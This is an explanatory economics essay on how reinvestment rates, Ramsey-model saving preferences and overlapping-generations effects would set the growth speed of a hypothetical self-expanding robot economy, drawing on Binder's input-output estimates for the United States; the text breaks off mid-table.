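# Reinvestment and demand in a self-expanding robot economy

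## What is a self-expanding robot economy, and why does its speed depend on reinvestment?

A self-expanding robot economy is an economy whose machines can produce every input needed to make more machines, including the robots that replace workers. None exists yet, but economists and AI researchers study the idea because labour has always limited how fast industry can grow. A steel mill can be built in two years, while a new steelworker takes about twenty years to raise. If machines did all the work, the speed of growth would depend instead on how quickly machines can make other machines, and on how much of the output the owners reinvest in mines, power stations and factories rather than consume.

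*The Industrial Explosion* (Forethought, 2025), a research note on the physical side of AI progress, describes a set of factories that replicates as a whole, with each factory making parts for machines that make parts for other machines. No single robot has to be able to copy itself, and few of the machines need to look like people.

### Why extra factories add so little today

If a country doubled its machines and buildings overnight while its workforce stayed the same, many of the new machines would stand idle because there would be no one to run them, and the rest would go to workers who already had decent tools. In the textbook growth model, where capital earns about a third of national income, doubling the capital stock raises output by only 26 percent (2 to the power of one third is 1.26). Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Each further doubling adds another 26 percent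 to output but doubles wear and tear, so at some point the extra output no longer covers the repairs and the stock stops growing.

*Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), a review of growth models, explains that rich countries have kept growing because new technology makes each worker about 2 percent more productive every year. As long as machines and workers need each other, the scarcer of the two limits growth, and workers are scarcer because nobody can manufacture them. Once machines can do everything workers do, this limit disappears. Doubling the capital stock then doubles the workforce too, so the thousandth factory is fully staffed and produces as much as the first. In the simplest model the paper discusses, output is A times the capital stock, plus whatever humans add, where A is the number of machines that one machine can build in a year.

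Land and minerals are in fixed supply, so returns would still diminish a little. Trammell and Korinek put the share of natural resources in income below 5 percent. At 5 percent, in the same kind of textbook model, each doubling of capital and robots multiplies output by 1.93 instead of 2. After ten doublings, the capital stock would be about a thousand times larger and output per unit of capital about 29 percent lower. Growth from accumulation alone would eventually fade, but only after an enormous expansion.

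### Consumption, investment and two kinds of saving

A country's output, or gross domestic product (GDP), is the value of the finished goods and services it produces in a year. Consumption is the part that households and governments use up. Gross investment is the part that goes into buildings, equipment, software and stocks of goods. Depreciation is the value that existing capital loses in the year as it wears out or becomes obsolete. Net investment is gross investment minus depreciation.

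In the United States, net investment was much smaller than gross investment in 2025. According to the Federal Reserve's *Financial Accounts of the United States* (2026), output was $30.8 trillion, private and government consumption was 82 percent of output, and gross investment was 21 percent. (The two shares exceed 100 percent because the country imported more than it exported.) Depreciation was $5.1 trillion, or about 77 percent of gross investment, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Consumption of Fixed Capital* (2026). That left $1.5 trillion of net domestic investment (Bureau of Economic Analysis, 2026), or roughly 6 percent of net output.

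Saving can also be gross or net. Gross saving is all the output that people do not consume, and net saving is gross saving minus depreciation. In an economy without foreign trade, saving equals investment. The reinvestment rate, s, is the share of net output that goes into new productive capital, not counting the replacement of worn-out capital.

Americans consume four-fifths of what they produce. In *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026), Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, attributes this to a shortage of workers. Binder argues that more factories would be of little use today because nobody could staff them or use the extra tools they made. The low rate of investment is then at least partly a sensible response to low returns on extra capital, and it is poor evidence of how much people would invest if those returns were high.

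Slow growth also explains why most investment is replacement. If a capital stock wears out by 6 percent a year and grows by 2 percent, its owners must build new capital equal to 8 percent of the stock each year, and three-quarters of that replaces what wore out. If the same stock grew by 80 percent a year, replacement would take only about 7 percent of investment.

### The growth formula

Let K be the value of the capital stock and r the net return on capital, meaning what a unit of capital yields in a year after depreciation, as a fraction of its value. When machines do all the work, the whole of net output is a return on capital, so net output equals r × K. Owners put the fraction s of it into new capital, and the stock therefore grows by s × r × K a year. Dividing by K gives the growth rate:

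growth = s × r

Capital that grows steadily at rate g is e^(gt) times its first size after t years, and it reaches twice that size when gt equals the natural logarithm of 2. The doubling time is therefore ln 2 / g, or about 0.69 divided by the growth rate. With a net return of 0.8, close to some of the estimates for a fully automated American industry, the results are these:

| Reinvestment rate (s) | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Size after ten years |
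|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.80 | 10 months | about 3,000 times |
| 50% | 0.40 | 21 months | about 55 times |
| 20% | 0.16 | 4.3 years | about 5 times |

The rates compound continuously, so a rate of 0.80 means that the economy is 2.2 times as large after a year. The machines are identical in all three rows. Consumption grows along with everything else, so thrift is less of a sacrifice than it looks. After about two years, owners who consume half their output are consuming more than owners who started equally rich but consume four-fifths of theirs.

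The same saving rate implies different growth depending on whether saving is measured gross or net of depreciation. Trammell and Korinek write the growth rate of capital as sA − d, where s is the gross saving rate and d is depreciation. Suppose machines produce 0.9 of their value each year and lose 0.1 to wear, which gives the same net return of 0.8. Net saving of 20 percent yields growth of 0.16, as in the table. Gross saving of 20 percent yields 0.2 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.08, half as much.

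### How to measure the maximum growth rate

A real economy makes thousands of goods out of one another, so economists can't calculate r from a single machine. They use input-output tables, which Wassily Leontief developed in the 1930s. These record what each industry buys from every other, such as the electricity and ore used to make a dollar's worth of aluminium, or the aluminium used to make a dollar's worth of aircraft. Companion tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry holds. The method has a respectable forecasting record. Binder notes that in 1945 Leontief projected American steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

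John von Neumann, in *A Model of General Economic Equilibrium* (1945), worked out how fast an economy of this kind can grow if it puts everything it makes back into production. Suppose an economy has only two goods, steel and machine tools. In a year, a tool can make either one ton of steel or one new tool, and each new tool uses up a ton of steel. An economy with 100 tools grows fastest if 50 make steel and 50 make tools, which gives it 50 new tools and a growth rate of 50 percent. If 75 made steel, it would get only 25 new tools and leave 50 tons of steel unused. An economy of this kind has one best mix of industries and one maximum growth rate.

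With hundreds of industries the reasoning is the same. Write x for the list of industry outputs. Setting consumption and trade to zero, all output has to cover materials (Mx), replacement of worn-out capital (Dx) and new capital for growth at rate g (gBx):

x = Mx + Dx + gBx

The matrices M, D and B come from the tables. Only one value of g is consistent with a mix in which every industry has a positive size, and that value is the maximum growth rate, or von Neumann growth rate. QuantEcon's online lecture *Von Neumann Growth Model (and a Generalization)* explains how to calculate it and the corresponding prices and interest rate, with working code. In von Neumann's equilibrium, the interest rate equals the growth rate, which matches the simple formula's result that growth equals r when s is 1.

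### Binder's estimates for the United States

The most detailed application to a robot economy is Binder's *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). Part 1 of the series uses the 2017 US tables, which cover 398 industries, and adds public roads, water systems and power utilities to the private capital stock. Binder assumes that machines do all the work and that production methods otherwise stay the same.

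The growth rate depends heavily on how intensively existing factories are used. Binder calculates it for four levels of use: actual operations as surveyed, full production within the shifts that factories already staff, round-the-clock emergency production with stops for maintenance, and a theoretical limit at which every plant runs all 168 hours of the week. He expects an automated economy to fall between the last two. In the table below, each growth-rate column includes the deductions to its left, and the doubling time is based on the last growth-rate column.

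| Use of existing plant | Free labour | Robots and computers at cost | Costlier mining and energy | Construction lags | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.45 | 1.5 years |
| Full production | 0.77 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 1.3 years |
| Emergency | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.59 | 1.2 years |
| 168 hours a week | 1.38 | 1.26 | 1.20 | 0.95 | 9 months |

Replacing the workers is cheap. Binder prices a robot body at $30,000. If it works nearly every hour of the year at $30 an hour, it does about $260,000 worth of work a year and pays for itself in six weeks. A server with eight AI chips costs about $425,000, including its share of the data centre, and replaces about 130 workers on a mid-range estimate of the human brain's computing power. The economy takes far longer than six weeks to double because every robot needs a factory to work in, and the factory needs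 steel and power.

The plausible range for the brain estimate spans four orders of magnitude, so Binder also tries robots and computing at ten times the cost. The emergency rate then falls from 0.79 to 0.46. In his later article he wrote that a tenfold increase would make no significant difference, which is hard to reconcile with a drop of two-fifths. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* worried that advanced chip factories are so complex and slow to build that they would hold everything else back. Binder replied that chips make up too small a part of the capital stock for that, though he granted that he had not studied the bottleneck in detail.

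Depletion slows growth more than robots do. As mines move to poorer ores, they need more equipment for each ton of metal, and Binder allows for two to three times as much for copper and nickel over the first several doublings. Metals alone lower the growth rate by only about 0.02. Oil is a larger problem because a fourfold expansion would use up most of what remains. The third column of the table accounts for all this by doubling the capital that mining and drilling require, which looks generous. When Binder models an economy that runs entirely on electricity, at the costs projected for 2030, the emergency rate before accounting for construction lags is 0.50 with nuclear power and 0.45 with solar panels and four hours of battery storage. He has since agreed with a reader that four hours of storage would not be enough.

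Construction lags hurt more the faster an economy grows. Capital tied up in a two-year building project produces nothing until the project is finished, and in an economy that doubles every ten months, it could otherwise have more than doubled. Binder's figures are based on an average wait of one month before equipment starts to produce and six months for structures. Since builders commit materials gradually, a six-month wait corresponds to about a year of construction, which is roughly how long the faster factory projects take today. Raising the average wait for structures to two years, with no other change, would cut the emergency rate from 0.79 to 0.49.

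Other rich countries give similar results. Using coarser data and assuming free labour and current use of plant, Binder finds rates from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France, compared with 0.54 in the United States. These results exclude Ireland and Britain because of faulty data. Forethought estimated a doubling time of about a year using two rougher methods. One compares the yearly output of American manufacturing with the value of its capital, and the other estimates how soon a robot would earn back its cost when the cost of new factories is included. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the first method, so the agreement is weaker support than it would be if the estimates were fully independent.

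### What the economy would consist of

At its maximum growth rate, the economy in Binder's model is mostly heavy industry:

| Sector | Share of US output today | Share at maximum growth |
|---|---|---|
| Construction | 4.7% | 19.5% |
| Machinery | 1.1% | 17.1% |
| Primary metals | 0.6% | 6.7% |
| Fabricated metals | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Electronics | 1.1% | 6.4% |
| Motor vehicles | 1.8% | 6.2% |
| Robots | – | 1.4% |
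| Data centres | – | 0.5% |

The shares use present prices, which would change a great deal. At those prices, robots and data centres together make up about 2 percent of output, while machinery grows to sixteen times its present share. The list also implies that "full automation" need only cover building, mining, smelting and assembly. Replacing doctors or babysitters as well would not change this growth rate, since their work does not help to make the next factory.

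### A ceiling, and the choices beneath it

Binder's rates are the maximum for given production methods. He considers them conservative because better technology could raise them. They also apply to an economy that already has the right mix of industries. The United States lacks that mix, and Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* puts its first doubling several years after full automation. Most importantly, the rates assume that nobody consumes anything. Vasco Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, judged that Binder's work shows such an expansion is possible but gives very little evidence about how likely it is. That is fair, because an input-output table contains no information about what owners want.

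A low reinvestment rate could slow explosive growth to nearly ordinary growth. At the emergency rate with all deductions, 0.59 a year, the economy would double in 1.2 years if owners reinvested everything and in about six years if they reinvested a fifth. If they reinvested 6 percent, the American rate in 2025, a fully automated economy would grow by about 3.5 percent a year and take about twenty years to double.

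An actual economy would fall somewhere between these figures, depending first on how its owners weighed consumption now against much more of it later. Even a far-sighted owner would not reinvest everything, though a founder with more money than anyone can spend would save more of their income than a family living off its shares. Firms build only when they expect someone to buy, so investment would also depend on whether people who had lost their wages still had an income, and whether those with plenty still wanted more. Governments could tax the machines' output to support their citizens, use it to make weapons, or order that it go into more factories.

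## How much of its output would a far-sighted owner reinvest?

Economists usually approach this question with a model that Frank Ramsey, a Cambridge mathematician and philosopher, published in 1928 to work out how much of its income a nation should save. Attanasio, in *Frank Ramsey's A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, points out that Ramsey was asking what a nation ought to do, and that he reached his main result without referring to prices or markets. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, Ramsey's imagined government adds up the lifetime wellbeing of everyone alive and everyone yet to be born, and chooses the plan with the largest expected total.

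Later economists applied the same mathematics to private families. *The Ramsey Model*, a textbook chapter (Groth 2014), treats a family as a dynasty whose present members act together and care about their descendants as well as themselves. Such an owner has no last year in which to spend everything, so it always has a reason to keep some capital growing. The model is unusually simple for a robot economy, because the net return r stays the same however many machines the owner has.

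### From a single dollar to a growth rate

Two numbers describe what the owner wants. The discount rate, ρ, is the yearly rate at which the owner marks down future wellbeing, including for the chance of not living to enjoy it. The elasticity of marginal utility, η, is the percentage fall in the value of an extra unit of consumption when consumption rises by one percent. An extra dollar is worth c^(−η) to an owner who consumes c, so doubling consumption cuts that value to a half if η is 1, a quarter if η is 2, and a sixteenth if η is 4. Owners with a high η gain little from being very rich later, so they prefer to spread their consumption evenly over time.

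Suppose the owner thinks about consuming one dollar less this year and investing it. The sacrifice costs c₀^(−η), where c₀ is this year's consumption. By next year the dollar has grown to e^r dollars. Each of those is worth c₁^(−η), where c₁ is next year's consumption, and the owner marks the result down by e^(−ρ) for the delay. If the gain is larger than the cost, the owner should invest more, and if it is smaller, the owner should invest less. Under the best plan, the two are equal:

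c₀^(−η) = e^(r−ρ) × c₁^(−η)

Rearranging gives (c₁/c₀)^η = e^(r−ρ). Taking logarithms of both sides gives the growth rate of consumption:

growth = (r − ρ) / η

Economists call this the Euler equation. Consumption should grow faster when the return is high, and more slowly when the owner is impatient or when extra consumption quickly loses its value.

The reinvestment rate follows in one more step. Capital has to grow at the same rate as consumption in the long run. If capital grew more slowly, the owner would eventually run out of it, and if it grew faster, the owner would pile up wealth that nobody ever used. Capital grows at s × r, so s × r = (r − ρ)/η, and dividing by r gives:

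s = (1 − ρ/r) / η

Take a return of 0.6, which is close to Binder's emergency rate after all deductions, and a discount rate of 0.02. The results depend heavily on η:

| η | Share of net output reinvested | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Consumption after ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97% | 0.58 | 1.2 years | 330 times |
| 1.5 | 64% | 0.39 | 1.8 years | 48 times |
| 2 | 48% | 0.29 | 2.4 years | 18 times |
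| 4 | 24% | 0.15 | 4.8 years | 4 times |

The discount rate has little effect on the figures in this table, because 0.02 is small compared with 0.6. With no discounting, the owner would reinvest exactly 1/η of income, or 67 percent instead of 64 when η is 1.5.

Changing ρ has a proportionally smaller effect on growth when returns are high. This may surprise readers who know the formula from climate economics, where people have argued for decades over whether to discount the wellbeing of future generations. Greaves's *Discounting for climate change* surveys that debate. At an ordinary return of 5 percent and an η of 1.5, raising ρ from zero to 0.02 cuts growth from 3.3 percent a year to 2 percent. At a return of 60 percent, the same change cuts it from 40 percent to 39 percent.

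Ramsey's 1928 paper rejected discounting, but he had been more sympathetic to it in an earlier talk to the Apostles, a Cambridge discussion society. Dasgupta (2023), in *Notes to Ramsey and Intergenerational Welfare Economics*, reports the economist Ken-Ichi Akao's explanation that the talk was about Ramsey's personal discount rate and the paper was about the public one. A private owner may well be less patient than a government ought to be, but at these returns a moderately impatient owner would build factories nearly as fast as a perfectly patient one.

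### Why a higher return raises both spending and reinvestment

A higher return has two opposing effects on how much the owner saves. Each dollar invested buys more future consumption, which is a reason to save more (the substitution effect). But the owner is also richer, and can afford to consume more now and still have plenty later (the income effect).

Consumption per unit of wealth is whatever part of the return the owner does not reinvest, which is r minus the growth rate:

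consumption / wealth = r × (1 − 1/η) + ρ/η

When η is 1, the first term disappears and the owner consumes a fraction ρ of wealth each year whatever the return. When η is above 1, consumption per unit of wealth rises with the return because the income effect is stronger than the substitution effect.

At a return of 5 percent, an owner with a million dollars, an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.02 earns $50,000 a year, consumes $30,000 and reinvests the other 40 percent. At a return of 60 percent, the same owner earns $600,000, consumes about $213,000 and spends the remaining $387,000, or 64 percent of income, on new machines. The reinvested share rises because income grows twelvefold while consumption grows only about sevenfold.

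As r rises further, ρ/r shrinks towards zero and the reinvested share climbs towards 1/η but never exceeds it. An owner with an η of 2 will always consume at least half of net output, even if machines copy themselves every week. For such owners, better machines speed up growth almost entirely by raising r, since s is already close to its limit.

### Reinvestment in a dangerous world

An owner who might not survive to enjoy the proceeds has a reason to consume now. The model accounts for this by adding the yearly risk of catastrophe to the discount rate, ρ. In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder suggests that conditions may not be stable during rapid growth driven by autonomous AI, and that existential risk or political instability could make ρ large enough to matter.

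Suppose the risk is 0.08 a year, which brings ρ to 0.10. With an η of 1.5 and a return of 0.6, the owner reinvests 56 percent of net output instead of 64. Growth falls from 0.39 to 0.33, and the doubling time rises from 1.8 years to 2.1. This response is small, given that the risk leaves only a 45 percent chance of surviving the decade. At a 5 percent return, the same owner would run down the capital stock, because the discount rate would be twice the return.

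High returns make the owner less sensitive to the risk of disaster because the reward comes soon. A dollar invested at 60 percent a year doubles in fourteen months, and the chance of disaster in that time is about 9 percent. The owner would halve the reinvestment rate, from 64 percent to 32 percent, only if they expected a one-in-four chance of disaster every year.

The calculation assumes that the owner can't change the risk and that a catastrophe makes all earlier saving worthless. Confiscation would have a similar effect on an owner who expected to lose everything, whereas an ordinary tax on capital would lower the r that the owner keeps. An owner who feared war but expected to survive it might build shelters or spread factories across several countries, and some of that spending would count as investment.

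### When it always pays to wait

If η is below 1, the formula can give impossible answers. An owner with an η of 0.9 and a discount rate of 0.02 reinvests 67 percent of income at a return of 5 percent, and all of it at 20 percent. At a return of 60 percent, the formula gives 107 percent, which is more than the owner earns.

To see what has gone wrong, suppose the owner delays an entire consumption plan by a year. The capital grows in the meantime, so consumption at every stage is e^r times as large. With η below 1, this makes wellbeing at every stage e^((1−η)r) times as large, while discounting for the extra year multiplies its value by e^(−ρ). Delay therefore improves the plan whenever ρ is less than (1 − η) × r. The same is true of the delayed plan and every later one, so there is no best plan, and an owner who kept choosing the better plan would never consume anything.

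The owner's problem has a finite solution only if the discount rate, ρ, is greater than (1 − η) × r, where r is the return. At ordinary returns, a little impatience is enough to meet this condition, and textbooks usually assume that it holds. At a return of 60 percent, an owner with an η of 0.9 would need a discount rate above 6 percent. When η is exactly 1, any positive discount rate is enough, and when η is above 1, even a discount rate of zero meets the condition.

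No real economy could postpone consumption for ever, because it would eventually run short of land or energy. *Limited factors and why optimal growth has led to destruction* (2025) adds such a limit to a model in which output is proportional to capital. Very patient owners then prioritise investment until the capital stock reaches its maximum, which takes a finite time, and afterwards consume a high, constant amount indefinitely. Less patient owners let capital and consumption decline, and extremely impatient ones stop investing altogether.

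### How quickly does extra consumption lose its value?

Most of the difference between a doubling time of one year and one of five comes from η, which economists have tried to measure in several ways. Chetty (2006), in *A New Method of Estimating Risk Aversion*, used evidence on how much people work. If extra money quickly lost its value as people became richer, a pay rise would lead them to work much less. Chetty showed how to calculate η from the way working hours respond to wages and to other income, allowing for the fact that people's spending may change when they work less. The working-paper version, *A Bound on Risk Aversion Using Labor Supply Elasticities*, took these responses from 33 earlier studies and found an average η of about 1. For η to be above 2, higher wages would have to reduce work more sharply than the evidence suggests.

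Drupp and colleagues (2018), whose survey Binder cites, asked more than 200 economists what values to use in Ramsey models. The most common answer for η was 1, and the average was 1.35. Those answers are partly ethical judgments about how much weight to give richer generations, so they are weaker evidence of what a factory owner would do.

Many other estimates of η come from attitudes to risk. Someone for whom extra money quickly loses its value will dislike gambles, because losing a thousand dollars hurts more than winning a thousand helps. *Relative Risk Aversion* (Elminejad, Havranek and Irsova, 2025) collected 1,021 such estimates from 92 studies and found that researchers tend to publish the larger ones. An earlier version of the paper corrected for this bias and gave an average of 1 in economics and between 2 and 7 in finance.

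However, these studies deliberately separated dislike of risk from willingness to move consumption between years. The standard model uses η for both, but a person might refuse every gamble and still be happy to wait ten years for a safe fortune. The growth formula assumes the return is known, so it depends only on willingness to wait.

Economists measure willingness to wait by how consumption growth responds to interest rates. According to the Euler equation, when the return rises by one percentage point, consumption growth should rise by 1/η percentage points, a response called the elasticity of intertemporal substitution. Havranek (2015), in *Measuring Intertemporal Substitution*, examined 2,735 estimates of this elasticity from 169 studies. Researchers had too often discarded negative and statistically insignificant estimates, which raised the average by about 0.5. After correction, the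 average was zero for studies of whole economies, which taken literally means that returns have no effect on consumption growth.

Studies of individual households are a better guide, since a robot economy's investors would by definition own assets. In an earlier version of the work, Havranek's *Publication Bias in Measuring Intertemporal Substitution* (2013), the corrected average for asset holders is 0.3 to 0.4, which corresponds to an η of about 2.5 to 3.3. At a return of 0.6 and a discount rate of 0.02, such owners would reinvest between 29 and 39 percent of net output, and the economy would double every three to four years.

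Binder puts the relevant range for η at about 1 to 2. Havranek considers elasticities above 0.8, meaning an η below 1.25, inconsistent with most of the evidence, so his results are hard to reconcile with the bottom of that range. Havranek's estimates seem the most relevant for predicting how owners would actually behave, and they point to slower growth than Binder expects.

### Do these estimates apply at a return of 60 percent?

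All of this evidence comes from economies where safe returns are a few percent a year. If people don't respond when their bank raises its interest rate from 2 percent to 3, it may be because they didn't notice or because the gain wasn't worth the trouble. A return that doubles their money in fourteen months would be much harder to ignore. Measured responses to small changes could therefore understate how willing owners would be to wait in a robot economy.

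Owners who would behave very differently at high returns can also be indistinguishable under ordinary conditions. When the return is 5 percent, each pair of values in the table below gives consumption growth of 2 percent a year, roughly the historical rate in rich countries.

| η | ρ | Growth at a 5% return | Growth at a 60% return | Share reinvested at a 60% return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03 | 2% | 57% | 95% |
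| 1.5 | 0.02 | 2% | 39% | 64% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 2% | 30% | 49% |
| 2.5 | 0 | 2% | 24% | 40% |

All four fit today's average growth and returns equally well. A patient owner whose wants fade quickly and an impatient one whose wants fade slowly are hard to tell apart until the return rises.

Another problem is that the formula treats η as constant over a very wide range of consumption. With an η of 1.5, the owner's consumption rises 48-fold in ten years, and studies of wages or bank deposits can't show how much an extra dollar is worth to someone 48 times richer. That value may also depend on what there is to buy. In his talk *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, Trammell imagines a society whose only consumption good is the horse. Economists there could have measured how the value of an extra horse declines, but this would have told them little about a society that also had medicine and air travel.

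### If the machines keep improving

So far the return, r, has been constant. If machines also became better at making machines, r would rise year after year, and owners might respond by saving a smaller and smaller share. Trammell and Korinek conclude that this share could not fall quickly enough to keep growth from accelerating, provided η stays below some fixed limit.

The argument starts from the Euler equation. A dollar invested today grows exponentially if r is constant, but double-exponentially if r itself grows exponentially, because the dollar's growth rate is then rising exponentially. An investor's consumption has to keep pace with the value of that dollar raised to the power 1/η, so it grows double-exponentially too. A high η slows consumption growth, but the growth rate still rises without limit because r does and η is constant.

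For example, suppose the return starts at 0.6, technology raises it by 10 percent a year, and owners have an η of 4 and a discount rate of 0.02. Consumption grows at a rate of 0.15 in the first year. After ten years the return is 1.63 and consumption grows at 0.40, and after twenty years the return is 4.43 and consumption grows at 1.10, fast enough to double in under eight months. If owners instead saved so little that growth stayed at 0.15, by year twenty any of them would be better off consuming a dollar less and investing it at a return of 443 percent a year.

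The exception is an η that rises without limit, and fast enough, as people become richer. To hold growth at its initial rate in the example, η would have to rise from 4 to 11 after ten years and to 30 after twenty. With an η of 30, raising someone's consumption by a tenth would make a further dollar worth 94 percent less to them. That is close to satiation, the point at which more consumption adds little or nothing to wellbeing. Many people expect very rich owners to reach it, so the exception may matter in practice.

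Natural resources could also prevent the acceleration. If land and minerals earn a constant 5 percent of income, as in one version of Trammell and Korinek's model, growth settles at about twenty times the rate of technological progress. Progress of 1 percent a year would then support growth of about 20 percent. Saving affects the size of such an economy at any given time, but not its long-run growth rate. A reluctance to save would therefore matter most in the early decades, while capital was still catching up.

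### Binder's growth rates with saving included

Binder applies the Ramsey formula to his maximum growth rates for the United States, after all deductions. The results in *The AI Industrial Explosion* are these:

| Use of existing plant | Maximum growth rate | With Ramsey saving | Implied share reinvested | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current | 0.45 | 0.23 | 51% | 3.0 years |
| Full production | 0.55 | 0.30 | 55% | 2.3 years |
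| Emergency | 0.59 | 0.32 | 54% | 2.2 years |
| 168 hours a week | 0.95 | 0.57 | 60% | 1.2 years |

These growth rates match an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.10 to within about 0.01. This η is in the middle of the range Binder considers plausible, and the discount rate is high enough to include a serious risk of catastrophe. If η were 3, which is within Havranek's range for asset holders, growth at the emergency rate would be 0.16 and the economy would double in a little over four years.

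In his later article, Binder called it "arguably conservative" to assume that owners would reinvest half of output, and said economic theory supports this. At a return of 0.6, the Ramsey model gives a reinvestment rate of at least half only if η is below about 1.9, or about 1.7 if the discount rate is 0.10. Chetty's estimate and the survey average are low enough, but Havranek's estimates are not, so half looks more like a central guess than a conservative one.

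In Part 2 of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder also writes that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving. He says it is unclear how to choose η and ρ, or whether the Ramsey framework is right for an economy changing so quickly. A military build-up could push saving far above the model's prediction, and attractive new consumer goods could pull it below. He therefore dropped the Ramsey model when simulating the transition and tried a range of fixed saving rates and fixed rates of consumption growth.

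His other reservation is that the model describes a single planner, whereas a real economy has many competing owners. Some might want wealth for its own sake or for the position it gives them, which the formula leaves out. Competition also changes who owns the machines. Suppose that owners with an η of 2 hold 99 percent of the capital and owners with an η of 1 hold the rest. At a return of 0.6, the first group's capital grows at 0.29 a year and the second group's at 0.58. After about sixteen years, the thriftier second group would own more than half of the machines, and the economy would be reinvesting nearly three-quarters of its output.

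## Who would own the machines, and would they save or spend?

The owner in Ramsey's model never dies, so the model describes a dynasty better than it describes most real savers. Ordinary households save out of wages while young and spend their savings when old. If automation destroyed wages, these households would have nothing to save. Several economists have warned that the capital stock could then shrink even as machines improved.

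### When the young save and the old spend

Economists study this possibility with overlapping-generations models. Each period lasts one generation, and in every period a young generation lives alongside an old one. The young work, consume part of their wage and invest the rest. When they are old, they live off their investments and spend everything, leaving nothing to their children. All of the next generation's capital therefore comes from this generation's wages.

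In the version by Sachs and Kotlikoff (2012), in *Smart Machines and Long-Term Misery*, the young start with nothing except unskilled labour, L, which machines, M, can replace. They save half their wage and divide it between machines and training, which gives them skills, S, in old age. Output is

Q = 10 × (L + uM)^a × S^(1−a)

where u is the amount of unskilled labour that one unit of machinery replaces. Sachs and Kotlikoff suppose that u suddenly rises from 1 to 10. (Their text sets a to 0.5, but the results in their table match 0.6.)

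| | Before | When machines improve | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines and skills | 2.55 | 2.55 | 1.01 |
| Wage of the young | 5.10 | 2.53 | 2.03 |
| Output | 18.1 | 51.9 | 22.7 |
| Lifetime wellbeing of those then young | 5.76 | 5.70 | 4.58 |

Output nearly triples at first. The old own all the machines and skills, so they collect 95 percent of output, and they consume their whole share. The young now compete with ten times as much machine labour, and their wage halves. They save half as much as their parents did, which leaves the next generation with fewer machines and less training. In the long run, wages and capital both settle 60 percent below where they started.

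Output still ends up 25 percent higher than before, because the remaining machines are ten times as efficient. Later generations are nevertheless worse off, because they consume only 1.0 in youth instead of 2.55. They consume about 21 in old age instead of 13, but in this model that gain does not make up for the earlier loss.

Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda (2015), in *Robots*, reach a similar result by another route. Their robots make goods with no workers at all, and each unit invested in robots returns Θ units a generation later. When Θ rises, savers move their money out of the machines that workers use and into robots, until both earn the same return. Workers are left with fewer tools, so their wage falls. The young save a fixed share of that wage, and capital falls with it:

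next generation's capital ∝ Θ^(−ε/(1−ε))

Here ε is the share of income that goes to machines in ordinary, labour-using production. In the paper's main simulation ε is 0.33, the young save 30 percent of their wage, and Θ rises from 1.25 to 2. According to the formula, capital and wages both end up 21 percent lower.

The losses are larger in *Robots Are Us*, by Benzell, LaGarda, Sachs and Kotlikoff, which models software instead of robots. Code that lasts competes with the next generation of programmers. Alex Imas, in *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, gives the example of chess, where nobody needs to pay for a better program once one beats every human. In the simulation he describes, the young save 20 percent of their wage, and the share of old code that stays useful rises from zero to 70 percent. National income rises by 7.8 percent, then falls to 4.2 percent below its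 starting point. Capital falls by 65 percent, wages by 25 percent and long-run welfare by 16.5 percent. When the young save 85 percent instead, welfare is permanently higher.

### Why the capital stock shrinks in these models

The decline depends on how much of their windfall the old save. In Sachs and Kotlikoff's example, the old receive about 49 units of income when the machines improve, while the young earn 2.5 and save half of that. With the same technology, if the old had saved a tenth of their income, the next generation would have started with about 6.2 units of machines and skills. That is more than twice the original stock and five times what the young could provide alone.

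Berg, Buffie and Zanna (2017), in *Should We Fear the Robot Revolution?*, make the opposite assumption about who saves. In their model, capitalists save and invest, while workers spend everything they earn. Income per person rises by 30 to 240 percent in the long run, depending on the version of the model. Real wages fall at first, and in many runs they don't start to grow for 20 to 50 years or more. In the case closest to a self-expanding robot economy, where robots can replace workers perfectly, wages stay below their original level forever, but robots and ordinary capital keep accumulating without limit.

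Berg and colleagues also assume that robots make ordinary capital more productive, as extra workers would. When robots are close substitutes for people, this feedback between robots and ordinary capital accounts for 84 to 94 percent of the gain in output. The feedback makes the boom bigger, but a change in who saves is enough to turn a decline into growth, as in the example where the old save a tenth of their windfall.

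Berg and colleagues object to the assumption that wage earners supply all investment, because most American wage earners live from one pay cheque to the next. Kotlikoff, in *Are We Missing the Real Danger from AI?*, criticises a rival model with a single representative saver for preferring elegance to reality, because it leaves out the harm to later generations. He is right that a model with one immortal family can't show income moving from the young to the old. But assuming that nobody leaves an inheritance is also far from realistic, and the choice between the two assumptions matters most when nearly all income comes from capital.

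Even with these savers, returns as high as Binder's might prevent the decline. In another version of the model by Sachs and colleagues, robots make everything that machines can make, and people work only in services that machines can't provide. Retired owners spend half their money on those services, which pays the wages of the young, who save part of them. With the same values as before, capital is multiplied by 0.13 × Θ each generation, so it grows only if Θ, the amount a unit invested returns a generation later, is at least 7.6. Berg and colleagues think decline is much more likely. But over thirty years, a 7.6-fold return is only about 7 percent a year, and a robot economy with a net return of 60 percent would far exceed that. The comparison is rough, because nobody in the model can reinvest within a generation.

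If people wanted no human services, there would be no wages, and the young would have nothing to save however high the return was. The only owners would then be people who already had capital and those they chose to give it to. In their December 2025 essay *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel therefore expect inheritance to replace saving from wages as the main way young people come to own anything. They also suggest that parents might give their children more of their wealth long before dying, since the children could otherwise be poor for most of their lives.

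### Would owners spend everything before they died?

An owner without heirs has no reason to leave any machines behind. The Ramsey model can be adapted to this case by giving the owner T years to live and having them plan to die with nothing. Consumption should still grow at (r − ρ)/η a year, but the owner can now start from a higher level:

consumption / wealth = a / (1 − e^(−aT)), where a = r − (r − ρ)/η

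With an η of 1.5 and a discount rate of 0.02, the results are these:

| Years left to live | At a return of 5% | At a return of 60% |
|---|---|---|
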